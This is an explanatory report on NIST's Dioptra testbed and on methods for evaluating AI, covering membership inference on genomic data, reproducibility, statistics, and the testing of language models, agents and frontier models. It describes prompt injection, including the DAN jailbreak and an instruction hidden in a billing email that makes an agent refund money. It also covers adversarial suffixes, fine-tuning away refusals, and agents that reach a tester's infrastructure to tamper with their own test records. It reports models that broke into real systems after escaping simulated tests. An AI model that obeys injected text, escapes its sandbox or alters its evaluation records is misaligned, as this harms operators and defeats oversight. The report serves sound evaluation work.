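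The 80% is hard to compare with other results because NIST gives no false-positive rate for it. The participants' datasets were also small, from about 50 records to about 200. With 200 non-members, a single false positive gives a rate of 0.5%, so a test of that size can't measure performance at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

Accuracy can also mislead in the reconstruction task. Most DNA is the same in every member of a species, so an attacker can get most of it right by copying a public reference genome. NIST therefore scored the attackers on about 30 highly variable genes, which were enough to identify more than 80% of the individuals. Even for these genes, the data format could inflate accuracy. Each value was stored as one 1 and three 0s, so an attacker who answered 0 every time would be 75% right and learn nothing. When the organisers gave credit for correct 0s, the attackers' scores rose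 to about 75%.

Neither attack required a specialist team. One entrant used OpenAI's GPT-4o with default settings to build a highly successful attack. The 40% result on dogs came after the organisers gave the problem separately to MITRE and Anthropic's Claude, and both found ways to handle the awkward data format. An organisation that tests its model only with old, standard attacks could easily underestimate what an outsider with an AI assistant can do.

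De Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, used NIST's test environment to try a membership inference attack that combines seven black-box methods. Another model learns to make the final guess from their outputs.

The tests don't show that differential privacy is useless for all genomic data. It works best with many people and few measurements per person, but medical genetic data is usually the opposite. A hospital may have 50 patients with a condition and millions of genetic markers for each. The organisers recommended reducing the number of markers before training so that the model can tolerate more noise, but they hadn't yet shown that this works.

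### Where Dioptra comes in

At the webinar, NIST described Dioptra as its "AI evaluation infrastructure" for genomic data, but the work was at an early stage. NIST and MITRE staff were testing StratoMod, a genomics model that classifies errors made by software for finding genetic variants. They were also preparing a demonstration of how Dioptra can record each step of a genomic analysis. Neither was a privacy test. NIST planned to publish the PETs testbed's code and data, and invited people to use them for privacy measurements and to run tests in Dioptra.

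NIST's slides list one poisoning attack and one privacy attack among the components that users can combine in Dioptra. The poisoning attack is Poison Frogs, a clean-label method for images, and the privacy attack is membership inference. The live demonstration covered only evasion attacks, and NIST gave no results for Poison Frogs or membership inference. It is unclear whether version 1.1.0 includes a complete, working example of either.

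The ART library in Dioptra's default workers already has poisoning, membership inference and extraction attacks. For membership inference, Vassilev and colleagues also point to two free libraries, TensorFlow Privacy and ML Privacy Meter, which a tester could add to a custom worker. The road-sign backdoor doesn't need an attack library. A few lines of Python can paste a yellow square on 500 images and change their labels, though training the models takes most of the time.

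## Repeating a test and reporting its result

People call a test result "reproducible" after any of three different checks. A second team can rerun the same code on the same data, which shows whether the code produces the reported number. It can repeat the test independently with its own code, which can expose mistakes in the original code. Or it can try the same attack and defence on other models and datasets, which is the only way to show that the finding holds more widely.

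Rerunning the toll bridge test with the same code would not reveal a scoring mistake. Suppose the tester includes the 20 trucks that the model misclassified even without a patch, as described earlier. If 12 of those 20 count as successes, the attack success rate is 107 out of 400, or about 27%, instead of 95 out of 380, or 25%. Every rerun would give the same 27%. A second team with its own scoring code would probably get 25%, and the difference would lead both teams to find the mistake. Neither team would learn whether the patch fools another vendor's classifier.

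Dioptra is most useful for rerunning an experiment. According to NIST, it creates snapshots automatically so that people can reproduce and validate experiments. It is less useful for independent replication, because a team that imports another team's plugins also imports any mistakes in them. It also makes it easier to swap in another model or dataset to test whether a result holds more widely.

### What a snapshot stores

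A snapshot is a stored version of one resource, such as a plugin or an entrypoint. When a tester creates a plugin, Dioptra stores the text of its Python files and the names, inputs and outputs of its tasks. When the tester creates an entrypoint, Dioptra stores its two graphs, its parameters with any default values, and its links to plugins and queues. If the tester later edits the entrypoint, Dioptra creates a new snapshot and keeps the old one available.

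A job points to one version of an entrypoint. In a script, the tester can choose the version:

```python
client.experiments.jobs.create(
    experiment_id=1,
    entrypoint_id=2,
    entrypoint_snapshot_id=57,
    queue_id=10,
    values={"limit": 2/255, "steps": 50, "seed": 1},
    artifact_values={"model": {"id": 31, "snapshotId": 88}},
)
```

The last line identifies the saved model, again by version. The line with the number 57 is optional, but without it Dioptra runs the latest version of the entrypoint, according to NIST's *Experiments Client Methods*. That is fine for a single job but risky for a long series. If a script submits 72 jobs over two days and a colleague edits the entrypoint after the 40th, the last 32 jobs run a different test under the same name.

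Dioptra also loads each artifact with the same snapshot of the code that saved it, so that later changes to the code don't cause the file to be misread. Suppose a plugin saves pictures as numbers from 0 to 1, and a later version saves them as 0 to 255 and divides by 255 when it loads them. If the new code loaded an old file, every picture would come out almost black, and the model's mistakes would look like the result of a very successful attack. The snapshot doesn't contain PyTorch, though, so an old model may still fail to load on a worker with a newer PyTorch version.

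Users can also register a file as an artifact by hand. According to NIST, if they don't link the file to a plugin snapshot, others can download it but can't use it in another job.

### Tracing a number back

Suppose a vendor reports a robust accuracy of 31.0% and gives the auditor the job number, 412. The auditor can work backward from there:

1. Fetch the metrics of job 412 and check that it counted 310 correct images out of 1,000.
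2. Fetch its parameters, then read the task graph and plugin code in the versions that the job used, to see how the code counted a correct answer.
3. Look up the artifacts that the job loaded, which should be the model and the attacked images.
4. Find the job that created the attacked images, and check its attack settings and which model it attacked.
5. Find the job that trained the model, and check its settings and training data.

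The fourth step can reveal that the vendor made the attacked images with a different model. This would be a serious mistake, because the 31.0% would then measure only how well the tested model resists a transfer attack.

The record is useful evidence, but users can alter it. NIST's Python client lets a user add a metric to an existing job with any timestamp, or delete the job. A user can also manually mark a job as finished, a function NIST provides mainly for testing and resetting failed jobs. The usual request for a job's metrics returns only the latest values, so the auditor should also request each metric's history, which might still show an earlier, less favorable value.

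Deleted jobs are a bigger worry, because a team could run a test with 20 seeds and delete all but the best result. A plan written before the test helps an auditor notice missing jobs. If the plan lists 72 jobs and the experiment contains 65, the auditor can ask about the other seven.

### What the record can miss

Snapshots cover the code and settings that users store in Dioptra. A result also depends on files, software and hardware outside it.

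| What can change | Where it is | What to save with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets and downloaded models | A folder on the host machine or a shared drive | A checksum of the files |
| Python packages | The worker's container image | The image's digest and a list of package versions |
| GPU and driver | The host machine | The GPU model, driver version and deployment settings |
| Order of calculations on the GPU | The machine-learning library and the GPU | Whether the code used deterministic mode |
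| Random seeds | The code, task graph or job parameters, if anyone set them | Every seed |

Datasets are the most important gap. NIST's *Add a Dataset* tells users to put the files in a folder that the workers can read, and jobs can then use them immediately. It includes no step for recording a version or checksum, and the settings for a new job have no field for either. If someone corrects 50 labels in that folder, the same job with the same snapshots can produce a different result.

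NIST's *Mount Data Volumes* shows how to make the data folder read-only for workers. This stops a job from changing the data by accident, but a person can still change the files on the host machine. A safer approach is to have the loading task calculate a checksum, a short code that changes when the files change, and write it to the job's log rather than to Dioptra's metrics, which hold only numbers.

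The software can also change unnoticed. A job specifies a queue but not a container image, so someone can rebuild the worker with a newer version of PyTorch and connect it to the same queue. NIST's download instructions identify images by tag, a label that a publisher can move from one image to another. An image's digest is computed from its contents, so it always refers to the same image. For a custom worker, the package list should give exact versions. Otherwise, two people who build the worker a month apart may get different software.

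GPU assignments are in a separate configuration file, as NIST's *Use Docker Compose Override Files* explains. The command `docker compose config` prints the combined settings, which the tester can save after removing any passwords. Another command, such as Nvidia's `nvidia-smi`, shows the driver version.

Even the same GPU can give slightly different results from identical code. Computers round their calculations, so the order of additions matters. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU does many additions in parallel, and their order can vary between runs. The difference can change the label a model gives to an image that is almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. During training, such differences can accumulate over thousands of updates and produce a noticeably different model. PyTorch has a deterministic mode that removes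 much of this variation on a given machine, but it often slows the code. The tester has to turn it on in the code, because Dioptra's job settings don't include it.

Dioptra records a random seed if one is set in the code, the task graph or the job's parameters. Python, NumPy and PyTorch have separate random number generators, so setting the seed for one may not make the others repeatable. A vendor's remote model can also change between runs without the tester knowing.

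A rerun can support the first result without matching it exactly. If the model classifies 310 images correctly in the first run and 311 in the second, rounding on the GPU is a plausible cause of the difference. If it classifies 350 correctly in the second, the tester should first compare the checksums.

### How precise is 31.0%?

A test on 1,000 images gives an estimate of how the model would do on all similar images. If the test images are a random sample, this formula gives an approximate 95% interval:

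p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

An approximate 95% confidence interval for accuracy is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of images. If a model classifies 310 of 1,000 images correctly, the square root is about 0.0146, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.029. The interval is 31.0% plus or minus 2.9 percentage points, or 28.1% to 33.9%. If testers drew many new samples of 1,000 images and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

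With 100 images, the margin would be about 9.1 points, and with 10,000 it would be 0.9. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. In the earlier example, the undefended model got no images right at a limit of 8/255, so the formula gives a margin of zero. A better rule for zero successes is to divide 3 by the number of images, which puts the upper bound on the model's accuracy at about 0.3%.

The formula also assumes that the result for each image is independent of the others. Suppose the 1,000 images are ten frames from each of 100 videos, and the model always gets all ten frames from a video right or all ten wrong. The test then has only 100 independent results, and the margin is 9.1 points instead of 2.9.

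The margin of error doesn't include other kinds of error. The photographs may all come from sunny days, or some labels may be wrong. The attack may be too weak, which makes the measured robust accuracy too high. Adding more photographs like these would narrow the margin without correcting these errors.

The interval also doesn't measure how much the result would change if someone retrained the model. Suppose a team trains the defended model five times with different seeds, runs the adaptive attack on each version, and gets robust accuracies of 42.0%, 44.5%, 39.5%, 43.0% and 41.0%. The average is 42.0% and the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, is about 1.9 points. The 95% margin for the average over training runs is about 2.4 points. With only three runs and the same spread, it would be about 4.7 points, because three results give a poor estimate of the spread.

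A researcher who claims that a training method works needs these repeated runs, but a buyer who will receive one finished model doesn't need to know how other models trained the same way would have performed. The buyer should still repeat any attack that starts from a random point, and count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly every time, since an attacker can also try again.

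### Comparing two defences

Suppose two defended models, A and B, face equally strong adaptive attacks on the same 1,000 images. Model A gets 420 right and model B gets 440, a difference of 2.0 percentage points. A calculation that treats the results as coming from two unrelated sets of images gives this difference a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so B's lead could easily be chance.

But the images are the same, and some are hard for any model. A paired comparison looks at where the two models disagree:

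| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 405 | 15 |
| A wrong | 35 | 545 |

The 950 images on which they agree tell the tester nothing about which model is better. Of the other 50, B wins 35 and A wins 15. The margin for the difference is now:

1.96 × √(35 + 15 − (35 − 15)² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000

This comes to about 0.014, or 1.4 points, so the interval for B's lead is 0.6 to 3.4 points, which excludes zero. The tester can't do this calculation from the two totals alone. It requires the result for each image, so the measuring task should save those results as an artifact.

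This is good evidence that model B is better than model A on images like these, but weak evidence that B's training method is better. If accuracy varies by 1.9 points from one training run to the next, retraining with new seeds could easily reverse a two-point lead. The team should train several models with each method and compare the average accuracies.

Choosing a winner from many candidates adds another error. If 20 defences are equally good, the one that scores highest was probably lucky, and its score will tend to fall in a second test. A team that uses a first round to pick the most promising defences should therefore set some photographs aside and use them only for the final comparison.

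### Wording the claim

A supported claim specifies the model version, the attack and its strength, the data, the metric and the error. In these invented examples, the claims in the left column go further than the tests support.

| Overstated | Supported |
|---|---|
| "The model is robust." | "Under a 50-step white-box PGD attack designed for its rounding step, with a limit of 2/255 per pixel value, version 2.1 had a robust accuracy of 42.0% on 1,000 randomly chosen road photographs (95% interval 38.9% to 45.1%). Its clean accuracy was 93.0%." |
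| "The model has no backdoor." | "Version 1.4 read 90 of 9,000 photographs with a small yellow sticker as speed limit signs (1.0%, 95% interval 0.8% to 1.2%). We tested no other trigger." |
| "Membership inference was only 52% accurate, so the training data is safe." | "The attack on version 3.0 correctly named 500 of 10,000 training records (5.0%, 95% interval 4.6% to 5.4%) and wrongly named 10 of 10,000 others." |

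The supported sentences are longer and less suited to advertising, but a buyer can compare them with another vendor's. A report should also give the job numbers and the dataset's checksum, perhaps in an appendix.

A report also needs to name its metric precisely. HEART's *Glossary* distinguishes robust accuracy, which covers all the images, from adversarial accuracy, which covers only those that the model got right before the attack. The undefended model got 960 images right before the attack and 310 under it, so its robust accuracy is 31.0% and its adversarial accuracy is 32.3%. For the defended model under the first attack, the figures are 56.0% and 60.2%. A vendor who compares the defended model's adversarial accuracy with a competitor's robust accuracy gains about four points from the choice of metric alone.

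### Using the result in a decision

The toll authority measured an attack success rate of 25% on 380 trucks, with a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. If 2% of its 200 daily truck drivers try the patch, the expected loss is between about $4,800 and $6,900 a year. If the authority had decided beforehand that it could tolerate a loss of $10,000 a year, it could accept the classifier as long as fewer than about 3% of drivers try the patch, even at the upper end of the interval. It can monitor that share after the purchase. The contract should name the model version the authority tested and require the vendor to announce new versions in time for another test.

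Suppose an auditor is checking a developer's report of 70% robust accuracy on 1,000 images. The auditor reruns the stored job and gets 70% again, then repeats the test with 500 new photographs and gets 64%. The margin of error for the difference is about 5.1 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the six-point gap. The new photographs may be harder, or the developer may have tuned the model on its own test images. Either way, the new test gives the auditor a reason to question the 70% figure, which the rerun alone would not have done.

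NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations managing their own AI risks. It has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers responsibilities and policies. In the bridge example, Map would include working out that drivers might disguise their trucks to save $16. Measure would include testing the disguises and recording the 25% success rate with its margin of error. Manage would be deciding whether to accept the loss, check licence plates as well, or reject the product.

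NIST presents Dioptra as support for the Measure function. Under the framework, organisations should document their test data, metrics and tools, and a Dioptra record can do this. They should also document risks that they can't or won't measure. The toll authority should therefore record that it couldn't test for poisoning, since a list of finished jobs wouldn't show this.

Dioptra sets no pass mark and issues no certificate. A finished job means only that the code ran to the end, and the model may still have done very badly. A good result doesn't show that untested attacks would fail. The phrase "Tested with Dioptra" on a vendor's website therefore tells a buyer very little about how the model performed, and the buyer should ask for the measurements.

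### When to test again

A result can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because someone may invent a better attack. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to prove that no finite set of guardrails, the rules meant to stop a language model's prohibited outputs, can withstand every adversarial prompt. In June 2026, NIST used the proof to argue for continuous monitoring and updating, in which red teams search for new attacks and organisations prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds. The proof doesn't provide a way to find those attacks, and developers can still make them too expensive for most attackers.

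An organisation can set its own triggers for another test, such as a new model version, a newly published attack or a change in how it uses the model. Stored entrypoints make repeating a test much easier. The toll authority could rerun its 72 jobs on a new version of the classifier in 12 hours, but someone would still have to add any disguises that drivers had invented since the last test.

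## Testing language models, agents and frontier models

Language models are harder to score than image classifiers because a question can have thousands of acceptable answers, while a photograph of a truck has one correct label. NIST first built Dioptra for image classifiers, but in July 2024 it released the first full version alongside guidance on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, pictures or other content. NIST's announcement includes a profile of 12 risks of generative AI, with more than 200 recommended actions according to SC Media. Dioptra does not appear to have been built to measure those risks, since the example experiments in NIST's workflow documentation test vision and audio models.

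Dioptra can still test a language model because it runs whatever Python code the user supplies, but the user has to write or find much more of that code.

### What changes when the output is text

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 requests that it should refuse and wants to know how many it answers. Reading every reply at one a minute would take almost 17 hours, so testers usually have a program score the replies. A program that searches for "I can't" would count "I can't stress enough how careful you should be with step three" as a refusal. A second language model instructed to judge the replies usually does better, but it also makes mistakes.

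Those mistakes matter most when the failures are rare. Suppose the chatbot really answered 40 of the 1,000 requests, or 4%. The scorer catches 90% of those answers and wrongly flags 5% of the 960 refusals. It flags 36 + 48 = 84 replies, so the measured rate is 8.4%, more than double the true one. A tester who knows the scorer's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

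Here that gives (8.4 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 4%. But the tester has to estimate the 5% from human-labelled replies. If the scorer wrongly flagged 10 of 200 labelled refusals, the margin of error is about 3 points, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7.3%. Having a person read all 84 flagged replies is better, because it takes under an hour and a half and finds the 36 real failures. The other four failures are among the 916 replies the scorer passed. A random sample of 200 of those replies would contain about one of the four on average, so it gives only a rough idea of what the scorer missed.

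In Dioptra, the tester should put the scorer in its own entrypoint and save the model's replies as an artifact. The tester can then run a better scorer on the same replies without querying the model again.

Language models, unlike image classifiers, also face prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to make a model do something that its developer or user didn't intend. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* summarises NIST's two types. In the direct type, the user enters the text. In one well-known example, users told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who could ignore the usual rules. In the indirect type, the attacker puts the text in data that the model draws on, such as a web page, and the person using the model may never see it. Both work because the model receives its instructions and the attacker's text in one stream and can't reliably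 distinguish them.

An image test can limit the attacker to changing each pixel by at most two brightness levels. Prompt injection has no natural equivalent of that limit, since the attacker can write anything that fits in the input. The result of a prompt injection test therefore applies only to the prompts tested and perhaps others very like them.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work on the third try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

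1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5%, in five attempts and about 87% in fifty. Two testers could correctly report 4% and 18.5% for the same model under the same attack, so a report that omits the number of attempts is close to useless for comparing models.

The 18.5% also depends on the attempts being independent, which they often aren't. Here are three ways in which a set of 100 prompts could have an average success rate of 4% per attempt:

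| Success per attempt | Prompts that work at least once in five attempts, on average |
|---|---|
| Every prompt works 4% of the time | 18.5 |
| Ten prompts work 40% of the time and the rest never do | 9.2 |
| Four prompts always work and the rest never do | 4 |

The tester should therefore make all five attempts with every prompt and count the successes, rather than make one attempt and apply the formula. An attacker who rewrites the prompt after each failure may succeed more often than any row of the table shows.

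Repeated attempts also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 5% of refusals, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 22.6% chance of flagging at least one of five refusals. A model that refused every time would then appear to fail on more than a fifth of the prompts, so someone should read the replies that decide the result.

### What comes with Dioptra

The middle column of this table follows NIST's description of version 1.1.0.

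| What the test needs | What Dioptra includes | What the tester can add |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere to run the code | PyTorch and TensorFlow workers, for CPU or GPU | A custom worker with packages for language models |
| Access to a model | None listed | Downloaded weights, or a function that calls a company's service |
| Attack prompts and a scorer for text | None listed | Python functions or an existing package |
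| A closed environment for an agent | None listed | A separate, isolated machine |
| A record of the run | Versions of the code, settings, metrics and saved files | Full replies, and the version name of a remote model |

The closest Dioptra's documentation comes to covering language models is its guide to custom workers, which shows how to add the TextAttack library. TextAttack mainly attacks text classifiers, for instance by swapping a few words in a negative film review so that a model classifies it as positive. A tester could install packages for running chatbots the same way. NIST designed the worker template for Python packages, so a tester who also needs operating-system software has to edit the worker's build file directly.

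### An open-weight model on the tester's own machine

Dioptra is best suited to testing models whose weights can be downloaded, because the tester controls the model, the code and the prompts. The tester puts the weights in the data folder and writes functions that load the model, send it prompts and score the replies. Dioptra queues the jobs and records the settings.

Memory is often the first obstacle. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and one with 70 billion takes up 140 gigabytes, more than a GPU with 80 gigabytes can hold. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts the larger model to 35 gigabytes, but the test then measures the compressed model, which may refuse different requests from the original.

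Speed is the other constraint. Generating a thousand replies of 500 tokens each takes nearly three hours at 50 tokens a second, and almost three days on a laptop at two tokens a second.

With the weights, the tester can also run white-box attacks. The PGD method for images doesn't transfer directly, because it relies on small numerical changes, such as raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01, and words can't be changed that way. Instead, an attack program uses the gradient to shortlist promising word swaps, runs the model on each one and keeps whichever works best. After many rounds, this often produces a string of odd-looking words that the attacker adds to a forbidden request.

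Anyone who has an open-weight model's weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing, so its safeguards need testing against fine-tuning as well as prompts. Dioptra is well suited to this. One entrypoint fine-tunes the model on a small set of examples and saves the result, and another sends the same forbidden requests to the original and fine-tuned models. If the model answers 4% of the requests before fine-tuning and 90% afterward, the 4% is a poor measure of what a determined person could get it to answer.

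The tester still can't measure how easily someone could have poisoned the original training data, because few developers publish all of it. Test results for the downloaded model also may not apply to a company's chatbot built on the same weights, since the company may add its own instructions and filters.

### A model behind a company's interface

Many of the most capable models are available only through a company's web interface or API. NIST lists no ready-made connection to such a service, which makes it easy to conclude that Dioptra can't test them. But a worker runs ordinary Python, and a Python function can send a request over the internet:

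```python
import os
import requests
from dioptra import pyplugs

@pyplugs.register
def ask_remote_model(prompt: str, model: str) -> dict:
    reply = requests.post(
        os.environ["MODEL_URL"],
        headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + os.environ["MODEL_KEY"]},
        json={"model": model, "prompt": prompt},
        timeout=60,
    )
    return {"status": reply.status_code, "text": reply.text}
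```

Dioptra can test a remote model, but the tester has to write the connection, and the exact format differs between companies. The worker needs the `requests` package and a network that allows outgoing connections.

The function reads the access key from the worker's settings. Passing the key as a job parameter would be a mistake because Dioptra stores parameters with the job. Without access controls, other users might be able to read the key and run up a bill.

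The function also returns the status code, which shows whether the request went through. Companies limit how many requests a customer can send, and a blocked request produces an error message instead of a reply. If 200 of 1,000 requests fail this way and the attack succeeds on 32 of the other 800, the attack success rate is 4%, but a scorer that treats errors as refusals would report 3.2%. If the company suspends the tester's account halfway through for sending suspicious prompts, every later request fails, and the same scorer would count each one as a refusal. Written permission, which a tester needs anyway, makes a suspension less likely.

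The cost of a test is easy to estimate in advance. Running 200 prompts five times each against four versions of a chatbot's instructions takes 4,000 requests. At 1,500 tokens per request and a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the test costs $60. Using a paid model as the scorer adds to the cost.

White-box attacks remain impossible without the company's help. The tester also usually can't see the company's hidden instructions or filters, so a refusal could come from any part of the system. This matters little to a customer who will use the whole system as it is, but a researcher who wants to explain why an attack failed needs more access.

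A Dioptra snapshot can't preserve a remote model. It stores the function above and the model name in the job's settings, but the weights are on the computers of the company that hosts the model. The company can replace the weights, change the hidden instructions or add a filter without changing the name, and rerunning the job then sends the same prompts to a different system.

Suppose 8 of 200 attack prompts work in March and 20 of the same 200 work in June. The success rate has risen from 4% to 10%, and the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The tester still can't tell whether the company changed the model or another part of the system. Requesting a dated version of the model helps if the company offers one and keeps it unchanged. Saving every reply with its date also lets someone else check the March scoring later, although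 nobody can attack the March model again once the company has withdrawn it.

### An agent that uses tools

An agent is a program in which a language model selects an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, receives the result and selects the next action. A mistake can therefore do harm before anyone reads the output.

Suppose the toll authority uses an agent to handle billing disputes. The agent reads a driver's email, looks at the photograph of the vehicle and can refund the $16 difference between the truck and car tolls. A dishonest driver could hide an instruction in the email telling the agent to approve the refund. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the authority runs the agent and the attacker only supplies data.

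Scoring can be easier here than with a chatbot, because the payment record shows whether the agent issued a refund. The tester prepares 200 disputes in which the bill was correct. Without the hidden instruction, the agent rejects 194 of them. With the instruction, it refunds 54 of those 194, so the attack success rate is 27.8%. The tester also needs disputes in which the driver deserves a refund, since an agent that rejects everything would have an attack success rate of zero. If the agent approves 184 of 200 deserved refunds, and a defence cuts that to 120, the authority may prefer to go without the defence and lose some money to dishonest drivers.

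Dioptra can run these disputes as jobs and save the agent's actions. The tester has to write the agent, or connect an existing one, and build a fake mailbox and payment system. The fake systems must return to the same starting state before each attempt. Otherwise a refund from the first attempt might make the agent reject the second request as a duplicate, and the attack would look weaker than it is.

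Agents are also awkward to run in a task graph because it can't contain loops. An agent chooses each action as it runs, and the number of actions varies, so the whole agent has to run inside one task. Dioptra can check the types of that task's inputs and output, but it can't check the agent's individual actions, which are recorded only if the tester's code logs them.

Isolation is a more serious problem, because a container alone does not isolate an agent. Each worker runs in a container, but NIST requires it to join a network with Dioptra's job queue, file storage, API and experiment records. The standard workers read the queue's address from a setting inside the container. An agent that can run commands there could look up that address and try to interfere with other jobs or with the record of its own test. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*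 (September 2026) that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated tests to the internet, where its models broke into real systems.

A safer design keeps the agent's tools on a separate machine that can reach neither the internet nor Dioptra's other services. The worker sends commands to that machine and collects the results. If the agent relies on a remote model, the worker also calls the model, so that machine never needs an outside connection. Before starting, the tester should try to reach an outside address from that machine rather than trust the configuration file. Dioptra can store the settings for this design, but the tester has to build and check it.

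### A frontier model tested for dangerous capabilities

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Governments and developers test whether one could help someone break into computer systems or make a chemical weapon. These tests differ from most of the tests NIST designed Dioptra to run, because the model may be working exactly as the user wants.

A poorly prepared capability test makes a model look less dangerous than it is, much as a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. For example, a model that finds 3 of 20 security flaws in an hour with basic tools might find 12 in a day with better tools. Refusals can also hide a model's abilities, so testers may want a version without the usual safeguards. If the model's weights aren't public, only the developer can provide that version.

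Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, developed one such test, DualChem, with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI, originally called the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Experts chose the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them.

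Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models often answered questions even after identifying a possible harmful use. The researchers found no increase in refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

With 600 questions, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so a lead of a point or two between models would mean little. Scale wanted to study "uplift", the help that a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. The score doesn't measure this directly, because a correct answer isn't necessarily dangerous and the test doesn't measure how well people do without the model. Testers would need to give similar tasks to people with and without the model and compare the results. If 10% of beginners succeed with ordinary internet searches and 25% succeed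 when they also use the model, the uplift is 15 points.

Dioptra could send the 600 questions to a model, score the replies and store the results. It doesn't supply the experts or volunteers, and it can't give a tester access to an unreleased model. Its lack of access controls is a bigger problem here than in the bridge test, because Scale keeps DualChem's questions private so that developers can't train models on them, and the replies may contain dangerous instructions. A team that stored the questions or replies in a shared Dioptra installation would have to trust every user with them.

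### Tools made for language models

Three free tools already provide much of the code that a Dioptra user would otherwise have to write.

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most general of the three. The user defines a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a scorer. Inspect can connect to many companies' models, run agents and their tools in separate containers, and keep a detailed log. It overlaps with Dioptra more than the other two do because, like Dioptra, it organises and records whole tests.

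PyRIT, from Microsoft, automates attacks on generative AI. It can rewrite a prompt in another language or a simple code. It can also use one language model to attack another over a long conversation, basing each message on the previous reply, which imitates a persistent attacker better than a fixed list of prompts does.

Garak, now developed by the chip company Nvidia, sends a model a large collection of known attacks and checks the replies with programs called detectors. It is quick to set up, but its results depend heavily on the detectors, so testers should read a sample of the replies.

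It is unclear whether anyone has connected Inspect, PyRIT or garak to Dioptra. All three are Python packages, so a tester should be able to add one to a custom worker and call it from a task. The task would save the tool's full log as an artifact and pass the main result to Dioptra as a metric. Dioptra would still handle the whole test as one step, much as it does with an agent.

The extra layer is probably not worth the trouble for a team that tests only language models, and starting with Inspect alone would be better. A company that already uses Dioptra for its image classifiers might want the extra layer so that an auditor could find the tests of both kinds of model in one place.

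### What the US government uses for advanced models

NIST has started a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), that seems a natural use for Dioptra. Its road map, published on July 24 (NIST, 2026), describes a service that tests models on data their developers have never seen. Outside organisations contribute datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

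Secret test data matters because a language model may have learned the answers to a public test from the internet. A model that can answer 60% of new questions would score 64% on a 1,000-question test if its training data included 100 of the questions and it got all of those right. Dioptra records which data a test used, but it can't show whether the model was trained on that data.

AITE started with three tests. All give the model text and images and ask for text in return, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*.

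| Subject | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A detection cost function combines missed events and false alarms, weighting each by how much it matters. None of the three tests measures resistance to deliberate attack, so a model could do well on all of them and still follow an instruction hidden in an email. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

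The programme launched with results from a single example model and will accept very few more in its first phase, although NIST eventually wants it to cover hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas. The road map, overview and FAQs don't mention Dioptra, even though NIST lists evaluations and challenges among Dioptra's main uses.

The government has revealed much less about its tests of hacking ability. In June 2026, President Trump told his team to write a series of tests for the most advanced American models. On August 3, a White House official said the details of these voluntary tests were final (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The official didn't immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

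The White House still hadn't published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Dioptra has any part in the tests. A realistic hacking test needs an isolated network of vulnerable computers, which would have to come from outside Dioptra.

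NIST's draft taxonomy of November 9, 2026 gives testers a common vocabulary for attacks on agents. Vassilev and colleagues wrote it with contributors from Northeastern University, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. It covers attacks and ways to reduce the harm they do, with an index of attacks on AI systems in general and a new index of attacks on agents. NIST intends the draft to inform standards and practice guides. Its announcement of the draft does not describe a role for Dioptra.

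The latest known version of Dioptra, 1.1.0, came out in February, before any of these federal projects reached its current form. A later version could include ready-made tests for the attacks in the new index. Until then, a tester can name each Dioptra entrypoint after the matching entry in the index, so that readers of the results can see which attacks on agents the team tried and which it left out.
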